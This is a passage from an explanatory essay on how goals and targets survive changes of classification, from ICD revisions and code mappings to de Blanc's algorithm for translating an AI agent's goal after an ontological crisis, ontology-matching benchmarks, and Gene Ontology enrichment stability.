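Anderson and colleagues correct for the revision by multiplying the old count by the ratio. The result, 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144, is the number of deaths that ICD-10 would probably have assigned to influenza and pneumonia in 1998. With this correction, the fall was about 0.7 percent. The target needs the same correction, so it becomes 0.75 × 64,144 = 48,108, and the government would have missed it by more than 15,000 deaths.

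A target of *T* deaths under the old revision becomes *C* × *T* under the new one. Without this correction, a ratio of 0.70 would meet any reduction target of up to 30 percent, even if the real number of deaths did not change. A ratio above 1 can hide a real reduction. If doctors had reduced deaths from Alzheimer's disease by 25 percent, the count would still have risen by about 17 percent, because 0.75 × 1.5536 is 1.165.

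The CDC lowered the Healthy People 2010 target for cancer from 159.9 to 158.6 deaths per 100,000, probably because it switched to a starting figure from 1999, when the cancer death rate was lower than in 1998. Progress made between those years no longer counted towards the target. The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 can't explain the lower target. ICD-10 assigns slightly more deaths to cancer (the ratio *C* is 1.0068), so correcting for the revision alone would have raised the target to about 161.0.

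### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that doctors fill in certificates much as they did in the year of the double coding. This assumption failed for Alzheimer's disease. ICD-9 put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, and ICD-10 moved nearly all of those deaths to Alzheimer's disease. Deaths under presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 in 1999. Someone who applied the 1996 ratio to the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 would expect about 35,300 under ICD-10, but the true figure was probably at least 38,400. The missing 3,100 or so deaths would look like a real increase in the disease.

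A ratio also gives only the net change. Both revisions assigned 9,521 deaths in the sample to kidney cancer, a ratio of exactly 1, but they weren't necessarily the same deaths. Nearly every specific type of cancer gained some deaths and lost others. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2.3 million double-coded deaths and found that the other revision put between 26 and 100 percent of a category's deaths in the matching category, depending on the cause. A ratio can therefore translate a target for a total, but not a goal about particular people, such as offering genetic counselling to the family of everyone who dies of kidney cancer.

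The CDC warns against applying the national ratios to a particular age group, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups. A target for people over 85 would probably need its own ratio, since many of them have several serious conditions when they catch pneumonia.

Some ratios depended on decisions that officials were still making. ICD-10 at first required a certificate to state that a *motor* vehicle was involved, which gave motor vehicle accidents a ratio of 0.85. US officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway could count without the word "motor", and the ratio rose to 0.98. Under the first rule, the number of deaths counted toward a road safety target could have fallen 15 percent just because some certificates omitted that word.

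Even an accurate ratio translates only the size of a target. Suppose a hospital planned to help meet the pneumonia target by preventing pneumonia in stroke patients. Under ICD-10, many of the deaths it prevented would have counted as stroke deaths, so the pneumonia figures would hardly change. The government could instead count every certificate that mentions pneumonia. That count wouldn't depend on how the rules select a single cause, but it would be larger, and reducing it would be a somewhat different goal.

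### Two maps that disagree

US hospitals and doctors record illness using their own, more detailed versions of the ICD. On 1 October 2015 they switched from ICD-9-CM, with about 14,500 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10-CM, with about 70,000. Payment rules, quality measures and definitions of patient groups written in the old codes all needed translating. *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses* (Boyd, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that consultants recommended a few months of double coding, but very few organisations could afford it.

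Most people started from the government's General Equivalence Mappings, a pair of files. The forward file lists every old code with its plausible new counterparts, and the backward file lists every new code with its plausible old ones. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) compares them to a two-way dictionary, in which the translation depends on which word the reader looks up.

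The forward and backward mapping files are often inconsistent. ICD-9-CM has one code for a benign tumour of the breast, while ICD-10-CM has separate codes for the right breast, the left breast and an unspecified breast. The backward file maps "unspecified breast" to the old code, but the forward file maps the old code only to "right breast". Translating a record to ICD-9-CM and back would therefore change "unspecified breast" to "right breast".

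Part of the reason is that each file must have an entry for every code in the system it translates from, but not for every code in the system it translates to. Boyd and colleagues report that the forward file uses only 24 percent of the ICD-10-CM codes. A rule translated with that file alone cannot include the other 76 percent, even when they describe patients whom the old rule covered.

The systems also divide some subjects differently. ICD-9-CM classified bleeding in pregnancy by whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, and ICD-10-CM classifies it by trimester. Neither set of categories subdivides the other, so a hospital can't derive either classification from the other. In a few areas the newer system has less detail. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for a first tuberculosis infection, based on how the doctor had confirmed it, and the guide lists a single ICD-10-CM code in their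 place. A goal to confirm more cases by growing the bacteria in a laboratory would need information from outside the codes.

### How many codes have an exact match

Boyd and colleagues sorted the codes by how they map in both directions. The table shows their results for ICD-10-CM and the same group's shares for ICD-9-CM, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Navigating the Complex Translations from ICD-9 to ICD-10*.

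| Counterpart in the other system | ICD-9-CM codes | ICD-10-CM codes |
|---|---|---|
| One, which maps back to the same code | 28% | 4,127 (6%) |
| Several narrower codes | 12% | 536 (1%) |
| One broader code, shared with others | 22% | 7,478 (11%) |
| Convoluted: the two files disagree or the links overlap | 36% | 57,013 (82%) |
| None | 1% | 669 (1%) |

*ICD-10-CM/PCS to ICD-9-CM Reimbursement Mappings* (2016), a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, makes translating back from ICD-10-CM look much easier. It reports that 88 percent of ICD-10-CM codes have only one ICD-9-CM counterpart. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The code for a benign tumour of an unspecified breast has only one old counterpart, so a translator has nothing to decide, but Boyd and colleagues still count it as convoluted because the forward file maps that counterpart to a different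 ICD-10-CM code.

A single counterpart can also be a poor match in meaning. In *Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues, 2026), three kidney specialists rated how well research categories called phecodes preserved the meaning of ICD codes. Twenty of the codes each had a phecode that no other code shared, and the specialists rated 60 percent of those matches as poor. The sample is small and the specialists judged only the names, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a one-to-one link preserves meaning.

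Counting codes may exaggerate the practical difficulty, because people use some codes far more than others. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, a study of internal medicine, found that 43 percent of the commonly used codes had mappings that could cause administrative or financial trouble, but those codes accounted for only 14 percent of payments. Rheumatologists had more difficulty, with complex mappings for up to half of their office visits.

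### What happened to the trends in October 2015

In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that the switch was almost instantaneous, with 99.8 percent of diagnoses in October 2015 using the new codes. They studied insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering about 22 million people in an average month. Using three systems that group codes into broader categories, they looked for sudden jumps in how common each category was. In one system, which the government uses to share money among health insurers, 20 of the 127 categories jumped by 20 percent or more. In another, which researchers and insurers use, 46 of 282 did.

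For the same claims, heart attacks rose by 131.5 percent in the insurers' system but showed no meaningful change in the researchers' system. The difference came mainly from a common type of heart attack that shows up less clearly on a heart tracing. The insurers' system began to include the codes for this type under heart attacks in 2015, while the researchers' system already included them.

Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4 percent in the insurers' system after the switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, and recorded diabetes without complications fell by 19.1 percent. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor might enter diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate codes, which wouldn't necessarily count as a complication. ICD-10-CM has a single code for the combination, and the system counts it as a complication. An insurer with a goal of reducing complications would have seen its measured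 results get much worse in one month.

Each of the ICD's broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, changed by less than 20 percent. A goal stated at that level would have been fairly safe, but someone running a heart attack programme needs a narrower one.

Other studies found smaller effects. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes Medicare hospital data in which the breaks ranged from a fall of 8.9 percent for irregular heartbeats to a rise of 10.9 percent for psychoses. A study of a million patients in the veterans' health system found that most of 34 chronic conditions stayed consistent. Kusnoor and colleagues add that researchers had generally not established whether a break came from the mappings, coders' mistakes, or the codes themselves.

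The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 could also distort measures of hospital safety. A haemorrhage that had one code in ICD-9 could have any of several in ICD-10, depending on the organ system, according to UIC Today's *New ICD-10 coding system may cloud hospital safety*. A hospital that left some of the new codes out of its translated measure would appear to have become safer.

### Four policies for a split concept

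ICD-9-CM code 599.72 covers blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope. The forward file lists three successors: "benign essential", "asymptomatic" and "other". Suppose a clinic set a goal in 2014 of examining at least 90 percent of patients with the old code within three months, because the blood can be an early sign of bladder cancer. In 2017 the clinic has 1,000 patients under the three new codes. Its doctors use the benign code only after an examination has ruled out a serious cause, so every patient with that code has been examined.

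| New code | Patients | Examined in time |
|---|---|---|
| Benign essential | 200 | 200 (100%) |
| Asymptomatic | 300 | 225 (75%) |
| Other | 500 | 480 (96%) |

The clinic could keep all three successor codes. It would then have examined 905 of 1,000 patients (90.5 percent) and met the goal. This policy is the most faithful to the old code, which covered all three groups. But the score rises whenever doctors use the benign code more often, even if they examine no more of the other patients.

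If the clinic kept only the closest successor code, it would probably choose "other", whose name is nearly the same as the old code's, and it would score 96 percent. The National Center for Health Statistics points out that the two codes are not equivalent, because the old one included patients who now have more specific codes. At this clinic, those are half the patients, including the 75 without symptoms whom nobody examined in time.

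Weighting the successors by past frequency requires knowing how the patients of 2014 would have been divided. The old code can't provide this, so someone has to reread a sample of the old files, which amounts to double coding on a small scale. Suppose that of 100 files, 10 fit the benign code, 50 the asymptomatic one and 40 the other. The weighted score is

0.10 × 100 + 0.50 × 75 + 0.40 × 96 = 85.9 percent,

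and the clinic misses its goal. The unweighted score was higher because the benign group had grown from 10 to 20 percent of patients and the asymptomatic group had shrunk. Weights suit a comparison over time, but they don't help the clinic decide whom to invite for an examination.

CMS had an easier task when it used frequencies to translate in the other direction, because hospitals had recorded the old codes in tens of millions of cases. Its choices still reflect its purpose and its data. For 6,216 diagnosis codes, it looked for an old code that led to the same payment, and it needed frequencies for only 206. The records came from hospital stays, in which pregnancy complications usually appear with a delivery. CMS cautions that outpatient clinics would see far more of these complications before the birth, so a clinic that used the map could record deliveries that hadn't happened.

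Finally, the clinic could ask the doctor who set the goal. Suppose she says she wanted to catch cancer early, so patients whose examination has already ruled it out shouldn't count. The clinic has then examined 705 of the remaining 800, or 88.1 percent, and misses the goal. Of the four policies, only asking adds new information about what the goal was for. But the clinic should ask before showing her the scores, or she may be tempted to choose a reading of the goal that the clinic has already met.

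Asking also takes time. About 36 percent of the roughly 14,500 old codes are convoluted, so a large insurer could have more than 5,000 questions to ask. Experts also don't always agree. Boyd and colleagues cite a study in which about 20 percent of clinicians disagreed about whether the official mappings were clinically correct.

It takes less work to calculate the score under the other policies first, and ask only if the verdicts differ. The National Center for Health Statistics suggests something similar for a new code, "toxic encephalopathy", that has three old counterparts. If a payment system treats all three alike, any of them will do. The choice does matter for research on toxic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The Center's guide recommends code 323.72 for this, apparently by mistake, since toxic encephalitis is 323.71 and the guide's own list gives 323.72 as toxic myelitis,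 an inflammation of the spinal cord.

Until someone answers, keeping all the successor concepts is the safest choice for a goal that protects people, since the clinic would do some unnecessary examinations but miss nobody. For a target that triggers a bonus, keeping them all could reward the clinic just because its doctors changed how they enter codes.

### The move to ICD-11

Countries face the same problem again as they adopt ICD-11. The World Health Assembly received it in May 2019, and Kusnoor and colleagues reported that it would take effect in 2022, with nearly 55,000 codes in place of about 14,400. Because ICD-11 moves stroke to the diseases of the nervous system, the comparability ratio should be well above 1 for that chapter and below 1 for circulatory diseases. A health ministry with a target for either chapter will need both ratios.

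The ministry doesn't have to do the double coding before it switches, as long as it keeps the death certificates. The US study reclassified deaths from 1996 using the conditions doctors listed at the time. Software coded most of them but left more than 450,000 for people to code by hand. Someone with only the old codes can't do this. For example, ICD-9-CM has one code for losing both feet in an accident, whether each amputation was complete or partial. ICD-10-CM records whether the amputation was complete or partial for each foot, so the old code has four possible translations, and only the patient's original record can show which is right.

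## Translating a goal automatically

A clinic or a ministry can send someone back to the old records, or ask whoever set the goal. An agent that replaces its world model while running may have nobody to ask, so de Blanc proposed an algorithm that translates the goal using only the two models. Other computer scientists have built many programs to match ontologies that people wrote. Most depend heavily on the names of concepts, which de Blanc's algorithm ignores.

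### The corridor as a finite state model

De Blanc's algorithm works on finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the observation may depend partly on chance.

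In de Blanc's corridor, the states are four cells in a row, here numbered from the left. The actions are "left" and "right", and an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. The agent sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so cells 2 and 3 look the same.

De Blanc represents a model with *n* states as a set of matrices. Each action *x* has an *n* × *n* transition matrix *T*(*x*), and each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. An output matrix *A*, with a row for each possible observation, gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the old model, the second column of *T*₀(right) is (0, 0, 1, 0), because a step right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. The second column of *A*₀ is (0, 1, 0), because the agent in cell 2 always sees neither end.

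The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. To translate its goal, it needs a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of new state *j* is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

(*U* ∘ φ)(*j*) = Σᵢ *U*(*i*) φᵢⱼ

### How the algorithm chooses a map

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. If the models differ only in the names of their states, φ should match the states exactly, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match. De Blanc expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

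The algorithm also looks for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can predict what happens in the other. To predict the effect of "right" in a new cell, the algorithm translates the cell into old cells with φ, applies *T*₀(right), and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹ *T*₀(right) φ should therefore be close to *T*₁(right). Computer scientists call this two-way simulation bisimulation.

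De Blanc measures the error with Kullback-Leibler divergence. If outcome *i* has a true probability *p*ᵢ, and the prediction gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

A perfect prediction has a divergence of zero. If the agent is certain to see the left end but the prediction gave this a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at zero it is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as the prediction. The algorithm then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

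Σₓ *D*(*T*₁(*x*) ‖ φ⁻¹ *T*₀(*x*) φ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀ φ)
+ Σₓ *D*(*T*₀(*x*) ‖ φ *T*₁(*x*) φ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in de Blanc's paper differs slightly from the one above. It compares *A*₁ with φ⁻¹ *A*₀ φ, and *A*₀ with φ *A*₁ φ⁻¹, but these matrices can't be multiplied because their dimensions don't match. In the corridor, φ⁻¹ has four columns and *A*₀ has only three rows. The paper's text describes the version above, in which *A*₀ φ should be close to *A*₁ and *A*₁ φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀. This version makes sense because the agent has the same sensors throughout, so its observations need no translation.

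In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which changes if the truth and the prediction swap places. With this measure, φ⁻¹ has to give some probability to every new cell the agent can enter. Otherwise the old model would assign zero probability to something that does happen, and the error would be infinite.

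### Two goals in the longer corridor

De Blanc's program searched by hill climbing, starting from random numbers and keeping small changes that reduced the error. The best φ from ten runs was as follows.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
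| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for old cell 4 and 0 for the others. The goal carries over exactly, as the bottom row of the table shows, with a value of 1 for new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The sensors help distinguish old cell 4 from new cell 4, because an agent in new cell 4 sees neither end, whereas old cell 4 is always at the right end. A map that equated the two would have infinite error.

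De Blanc didn't try a goal about the middle of the corridor, such as standing in the third cell. That goal translates to the third row of the table, so new cell 3 has a utility of 0.496 and new cell 4 has a utility of 1. The agent will walk past new cell 3 and stand in new cell 4.

Whether this is right depends on why the owner chose the third cell. In the old corridor, it was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end, but in the new corridor these are different cells. The fourth cell is correct if the owner wanted the agent beside a charger at the right end, but the agent should stay in the third if the owner had counted three cells from the front door to where visitors wait. The algorithm chooses the fourth because it behaves more like the old third cell, since one step right from either leads to the end.

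The value of 0.496 is also odd. An agent that maximises expected utility will treat standing in new cell 3 like a gamble with a 49.6 percent chance of success. But the agent knows exactly where it is. The doubt is about what the owner meant, so no observation of the corridor could show whether the gamble had succeeded. Having the agent ask the owner whenever φ splits a state between several old ones wouldn't help here, because φ maps new cell 4 to a single old state and the agent would go there without asking.

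### Limits of the method

Even the best map predicts the middle of the corridor poorly. A step right from new cell 3 leads to new cell 4, but the old model, using the published maps, gives this a probability of only 0.36 and gives 0.496 to the right end. Some error is unavoidable because the old corridor has no cell that is two steps from both ends.

The search can also stop at a local optimum, a map that no small change would improve although a better one exists elsewhere. De Blanc's program found several. The published result isn't quite a local optimum, because its φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cell 1 with a probability of 0.014, and moving that probability to new cell 2 would reduce the total error. This doesn't affect the two goals above, because only φ is used to translate them. But in a larger model, two runs of the same program could give the agent different goals.

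De Blanc acknowledges that the method is too slow for large models. If the farmer's pond can hold 0 to 200 fish and 0 to 200 frogs, the old model has 40,401 states. If the new model counts adult fish, fry and frogs separately, each from 0 to 200, it has about 8.1 million states, and φ alone has about 328 billion entries.

The method also requires a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions in both models. De Blanc left new sensors, continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have made some progress on models whose actions differ. They compare Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions and rewards. According to *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), one family of measures can compare processes with different sets of actions. *A Generalized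 Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a map between actions to the map between states, so that a program can use what it learned in one process in another.

These measures have an advantage over de Blanc's agent. In the standard version, which *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) describes, two states are similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states, so the measure wouldn't equate two states that differ in something the owner cares about. But calculating it requires the rewards in both models, and after an ontological crisis the new model has none until someone translates the goal.

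De Blanc's algorithm does not use the goal to choose φ, so every goal gets the same map. The corridor with visitors and the corridor with a charger have identical matrices. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because changing ontologies raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. That criticism is fair for the third cell, where no algorithm given only the two models could give both owners what they want, but it seems too strong for the right end of the corridor, where the algorithm gives the answer almost anyone would want.

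### Matching ontologies that people wrote

A program that matched the cells by name would pair "third cell" with "third cell", so it would give the opposite answer to de Blanc's. Most programs that match human-made ontologies rely mainly on names. The simplest ones pair concepts whose labels are identical or similarly spelled. Others also compare each concept's neighbours, and are more likely to pair two concepts if their parents and parts match. More recent programs use language models to turn each concept's description into numbers that can be compared, or to judge directly whether two concepts mean the same thing.

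The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared such programs since 2004. For each task, experts or existing databases supply a reference alignment, a list of pairs that count as correct. Precision is the share of a program's pairs that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the program found. The F-measure combines them:

*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

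*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems in 12 tracks. In the anatomy track, the system Matcha proposed 1,485 pairs of human and mouse body parts. Its precision was 0.951, so about 1,412 of the pairs were correct. Its recall was 0.931, so it missed about 105 correct pairs. Its F-measure was 0.941. The table gives the best F-measure in each track.

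| Track | What the systems had to match | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Human and mouse body parts | 0.94 |
| Knowledge graph | Fan wikis about films, games and comics | 0.90 |
| Bio-ML | Five pairs of biomedical ontologies, without training examples | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Interactive | Anatomy and conference tasks, with correct answers to the system's questions | 0.93 and 0.79 |
| Conference | Small ontologies about organising conferences | 0.65 |
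| Circular economy | Ontologies of reuse, bioproducts and materials | 0.65 |
| Digital humanities | Vocabularies from archaeology, history and computing | 0.64 |
| Complex | Concepts that match only a combination of other concepts | 0.09 to 0.59, with partial credit |
| Multifarm | Conference ontologies in different languages | 0.44 |
| Archaeology multilingual | Archaeological terms in four languages | 0.33 |
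| Beyond equivalence | Broader, narrower and overlapping concepts as well as equivalent ones | 0.19 |
| Pharmacogenomics | Records that link drugs, genes and effects | No valid result |

Even the top score would leave many goals incomplete. If a goal used ten concepts and each had an independent 93.1 percent chance of a correct match, all ten would be matched correctly only 49 percent of the time. Systems may not improve soon, since Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues see a "performance plateau" in the tracks that match concepts.

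Shared names also account for much of the anatomy score. A program that only pairs identical labels has a recall of 0.622 on this task. On the remaining pairs, whose names differ, Matcha had a recall of 0.82, while a system called LSMatch had a recall of only 0.037.

In the pharmacogenomics track, the records had no labels to compare. Each record is a combination, for example that patients with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6 get no effect from codeine. None of the systems the organisers tried produced a valid result. When they added labels, the well-established system LogMap started to match records, but changing what the records were linked to made no difference, so it appears to have used only the labels. Matcha could match a pair of unlabelled records but ran out of memory on the full tasks.

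The complex track is closer to what translating a goal often requires. One ontology may have the concept "accepted paper" while another has only "paper" and "decision", so the correct translation is "paper whose decision is acceptance". Matcha was the only entrant in the part of the track that experts checked by hand, and none of its combinations was correct.

### Help from people and language models

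Some systems ask a person about doubtful pairs. The interactive track simulates this person with a program that looks up the answers and can deliberately give wrong ones. On the conference tasks, a system called ALIN asked 187 questions, and its F-measure rose from 0.665 to 0.79 when all the answers were right. When a fifth of the answers were wrong, its F-measure was 0.635, lower than without asking.

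A language model can answer such questions more cheaply. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) use one to check only the pairs for which the matching program's result is uncertain. Their approach ranked in the top two overall in the Bio-ML track. In the anatomy track, adding a language model to LogMap in this way raised its precision from 0.917 to 0.964 and lowered its recall from 0.848 to 0.842.

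Language models can still mismatch concepts that share a name. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, tried to match two British data standards, one for defence and security and one for buildings and infrastructure. Both have a concept called "event". In the defence standard, an event lasts for some time and has participants, but in the other it is an instant with no duration or participants. The correct match for the defence concept is "activity", but two versions of LogMap and two versions of a language model all paired "event" with "event". The language models answered only 12 questions, so their overall scores of 6 and 7 mean little, but this error would matter when translating a goal. If a security team wanted no event to last more than an hour, the mistranslated goal would always be met, because events in the other standard have no duration.

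### Concepts that have no equivalent

A high score in the anatomy track shows that a system can find equivalents where they exist. More than half of the 3,304 human concepts have no equivalent in the reference alignment. In the competition, a system is right to leave these concepts unmatched, but a goal about any of them is then undefined.

In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder these cases are. They started from pairs of ontologies with known equivalents. For some concepts in the first ontology, they deleted the equivalent from the second and attached its subclasses to its parent. That parent then became the correct answer, because it was the nearest broader concept.

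Their system, AgentMap, first retrieves the five concepts whose descriptions are most similar and asks a language model whether any of them is equivalent. If the model finds one, it compares that concept with its closest parent and child, in case one of those fits better. If it finds none, it looks for a broader concept among the five, then among their parents, and then among their grandparents. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

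| Subject | Equivalent present | Equivalent deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.981 | 0.378 |
| Body parts | 0.957 | 0.354 |
| Diseases | 0.944 | 0.513 |
| Food | 0.753 | 0.174 |

For drugs, Song and colleagues also gave the same language model just the five retrieved concepts and a single prompt. It scored 0.981 when the equivalent was present, the same as AgentMap, but 0.026 when it was deleted. Comparing the two systems only when the equivalent was present would have shown no difference.

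Part of the difficulty is recognising that no equivalent exists, but AgentMap still scored only 0.28 to 0.56 when Song and colleagues told it in advance that there was none. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since an answer one level too general counts as wrong. AgentMap also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model that newer ones have long surpassed. Song and colleagues tried four other models and none did much better, but all four were older still.

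The beyond equivalence track suggests that such cases are common in practice. For one pair of product catalogues, the reference alignment lists 255 equivalent pairs and 19,365 that are broader, narrower or overlapping. A program that found every equivalent pair and nothing else would have a recall of 1.3 percent. The best F-measure on this pair was below 0.01. Exact matches are easier to make than the others, as they were in the hand-made mappings between versions of the ICD.

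Replacing a concept with a broader one can ruin a goal, even when the broader concept is correct. Suppose the farmer's new ontology has no concept for eels, and a program replaces "eel" with "fish". A goal to keep 20 eels becomes a goal to keep 20 fish, which the farmer could meet without any eels. A goal to sell no eels becomes a goal to sell no fish, which still protects the eels but also stops the farmer from selling the other fish the business depends on.

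A translator therefore needs the direction of each link. Rovai wrote a program that uses a logical reasoner to test each pair of matching concepts on an expert's list in both directions. The tests showed that every "entity" in the defence standard can count as an "individual" in the other standard, but not the reverse, because the other standard also counts activities as individuals. When Rovai instead treated all the expert's matches as exact equivalences, 100 concepts in the defence standard, including "witness" and "customer", could no longer have any members, so a goal to protect every witness would be met automatically.

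Rovai's program can weaken or reverse a link, but it can't find a match that the expert missed. Sometimes no match exists. OAEI (2026) added a defence track to its next campaign, and the track's dataset includes a task in which systems may answer that no candidate is equivalent. For a goal, that answer is often better than the closest available match, because the program can then stop and prompt the owner.

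## Testing whether old conclusions survive a revision

Even when a translator finds a match for every concept in a goal, someone still has to check that the restated goal gives the right verdicts. The Gene Ontology is a good place to look for evidence because its archive goes back more than twenty years, and biologists can reanalyze the data from an old experiment with any release. As with the double coding of death certificates, the data stay the same, so any change in the conclusion must come from the ontology or its annotations.

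### Enrichment analysis

An experiment on a disease often produces a list of several hundred genes that are unusually active or inactive in patients. To interpret the list, biologists look for Gene Ontology terms that apply to more of its genes than chance would explain. They call this enrichment analysis. About 10,000 papers a year mention it or the closely related "pathway analysis", according to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026).

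Suppose there are *N* genes in total, *K* of them have an annotation to some term, and the list contains *n* genes. If the list were a random draw, the probability that it would include at least *k* of the annotated genes is

*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σₓ C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where *x* runs from *k* up to the smaller of *K* and *n*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Hale, Thapa and Ghersi (2019), in *FunSet*, use this formula in their software. The result is a p-value, and by convention a term is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

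Tomczak and colleagues tried this on 967 genes whose activity changes in people with influenza. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the infection by producing a protein called interferon-gamma, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" should be over-represented. But up to 2011 only 15 human genes had an annotation to it, and 2 of those were in the list. Assuming a total of 20,000 genes, a random list of 967 would contain 0.73 of the 15 on average. The chance of none is 0.475 and the chance of exactly one is 0.363, so the chance of two or more is

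1 − 0.475 − 0.363 = 0.162.

About one random list in six would do as well, so the result is not significant.

By 2012, 87 genes had the annotation. If the same share of them were in the list, that would be about 12 genes, where chance predicts 4.2, and the p-value would be about 0.001. In both years the list has nearly three times as many of these genes as chance predicts, but two genes could easily be luck and twelve could not. (With a total of 15,000 genes, the two p-values would be about 0.25 and 0.01.)

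An analysis tests thousands of terms at once, so some will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. When Bora and colleagues analysed random lists of genes with a stricter cutoff of 0.01, they still got an average of 10.4 significant results per list. A standard correction reduced the average to 0.02. Tomczak and colleagues applied such a correction and found that the interferon term was significant only from 2012.

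The same 967 genes thus gave three different results. Before March 2008 the ontology had no such term, so nobody could ask the question. From 2008 to 2011 the answer was no, and from 2012 it was yes. Tomczak and colleagues think the new annotations came from the surge of research after the 2009 influenza pandemic. They worry that biologists who ran the analysis earlier may have misread or discarded good data.

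### How much of an old result comes back

Tomczak and colleagues repeated the exercise for 104 disease analyses. For each one, they compared the significant terms under older versions with those under the version of March 2015, using the Jaccard index:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (terms in both results) / (terms in either result)

If two results have ten terms each and share five, their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. When Tomczak and colleagues set only the ontology back to 2004, the median index was 0.27. When they set only the annotations back, to any year from 2004 to 2010, the median was between 0.038 and 0.1.

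These figures make the old conclusions look worse than they were, because the index also falls when a new result adds terms. The influenza list had 4 significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015. Even if all four had survived, the index would have been at most 4/112, or 0.036.

Hale and colleagues analysed one list of cancer genes with the 2013 and 2018 versions and found that 64 terms had lost their significance and 364 had gained it, for a total of 630 significant terms in 2018. So 266 of the 330 terms from 2013 survived, or 81 percent. The Jaccard index is only 0.38 because it also counts the additions, so someone who had relied on the 2013 result would care more about the 81 percent.

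### Why other studies found more stability

Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*. They analysed two sets of genes, one from primates and one from rodents, that seem to have evolved under natural selection. Between the 2007 and 2010 versions of the ontology, 15 of the 19 significant terms for primates remained significant and three new ones appeared. For rodents, only 8 of 23 remained significant, and no new ones appeared.

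Groß and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared terms divided by the total number of terms in the two results. To allow approximate matches, they then grouped significant terms that were directly linked in the ontology into regions, and counted a region as stable if it shared at least one term with a region in the other result. The table adds the Jaccard index for comparison.

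| Measure | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Dice index | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Regions of related terms | 1 | 0.875 |

Approximate matching makes sense if a biologist would draw the same conclusion from either of two neighbouring terms, but this version is lenient. The 2007 rodent result had a region of 19 terms about responses to stimuli. Thirteen of them were no longer significant in 2010, yet the measure still counted the region as fully stable. It did detect the complete loss of another region, about the breakdown of molecules.

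In the largest study, *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018) introduced a website called GOtrack. For each of 2,573 published gene lists, they compared the result it would have given when it was published with its result in January 2018. As a baseline, they compared the old results of some lists with the new results of unrelated lists. They counted a list as stable if its own two results were more similar than 95 percent of these unrelated pairs.

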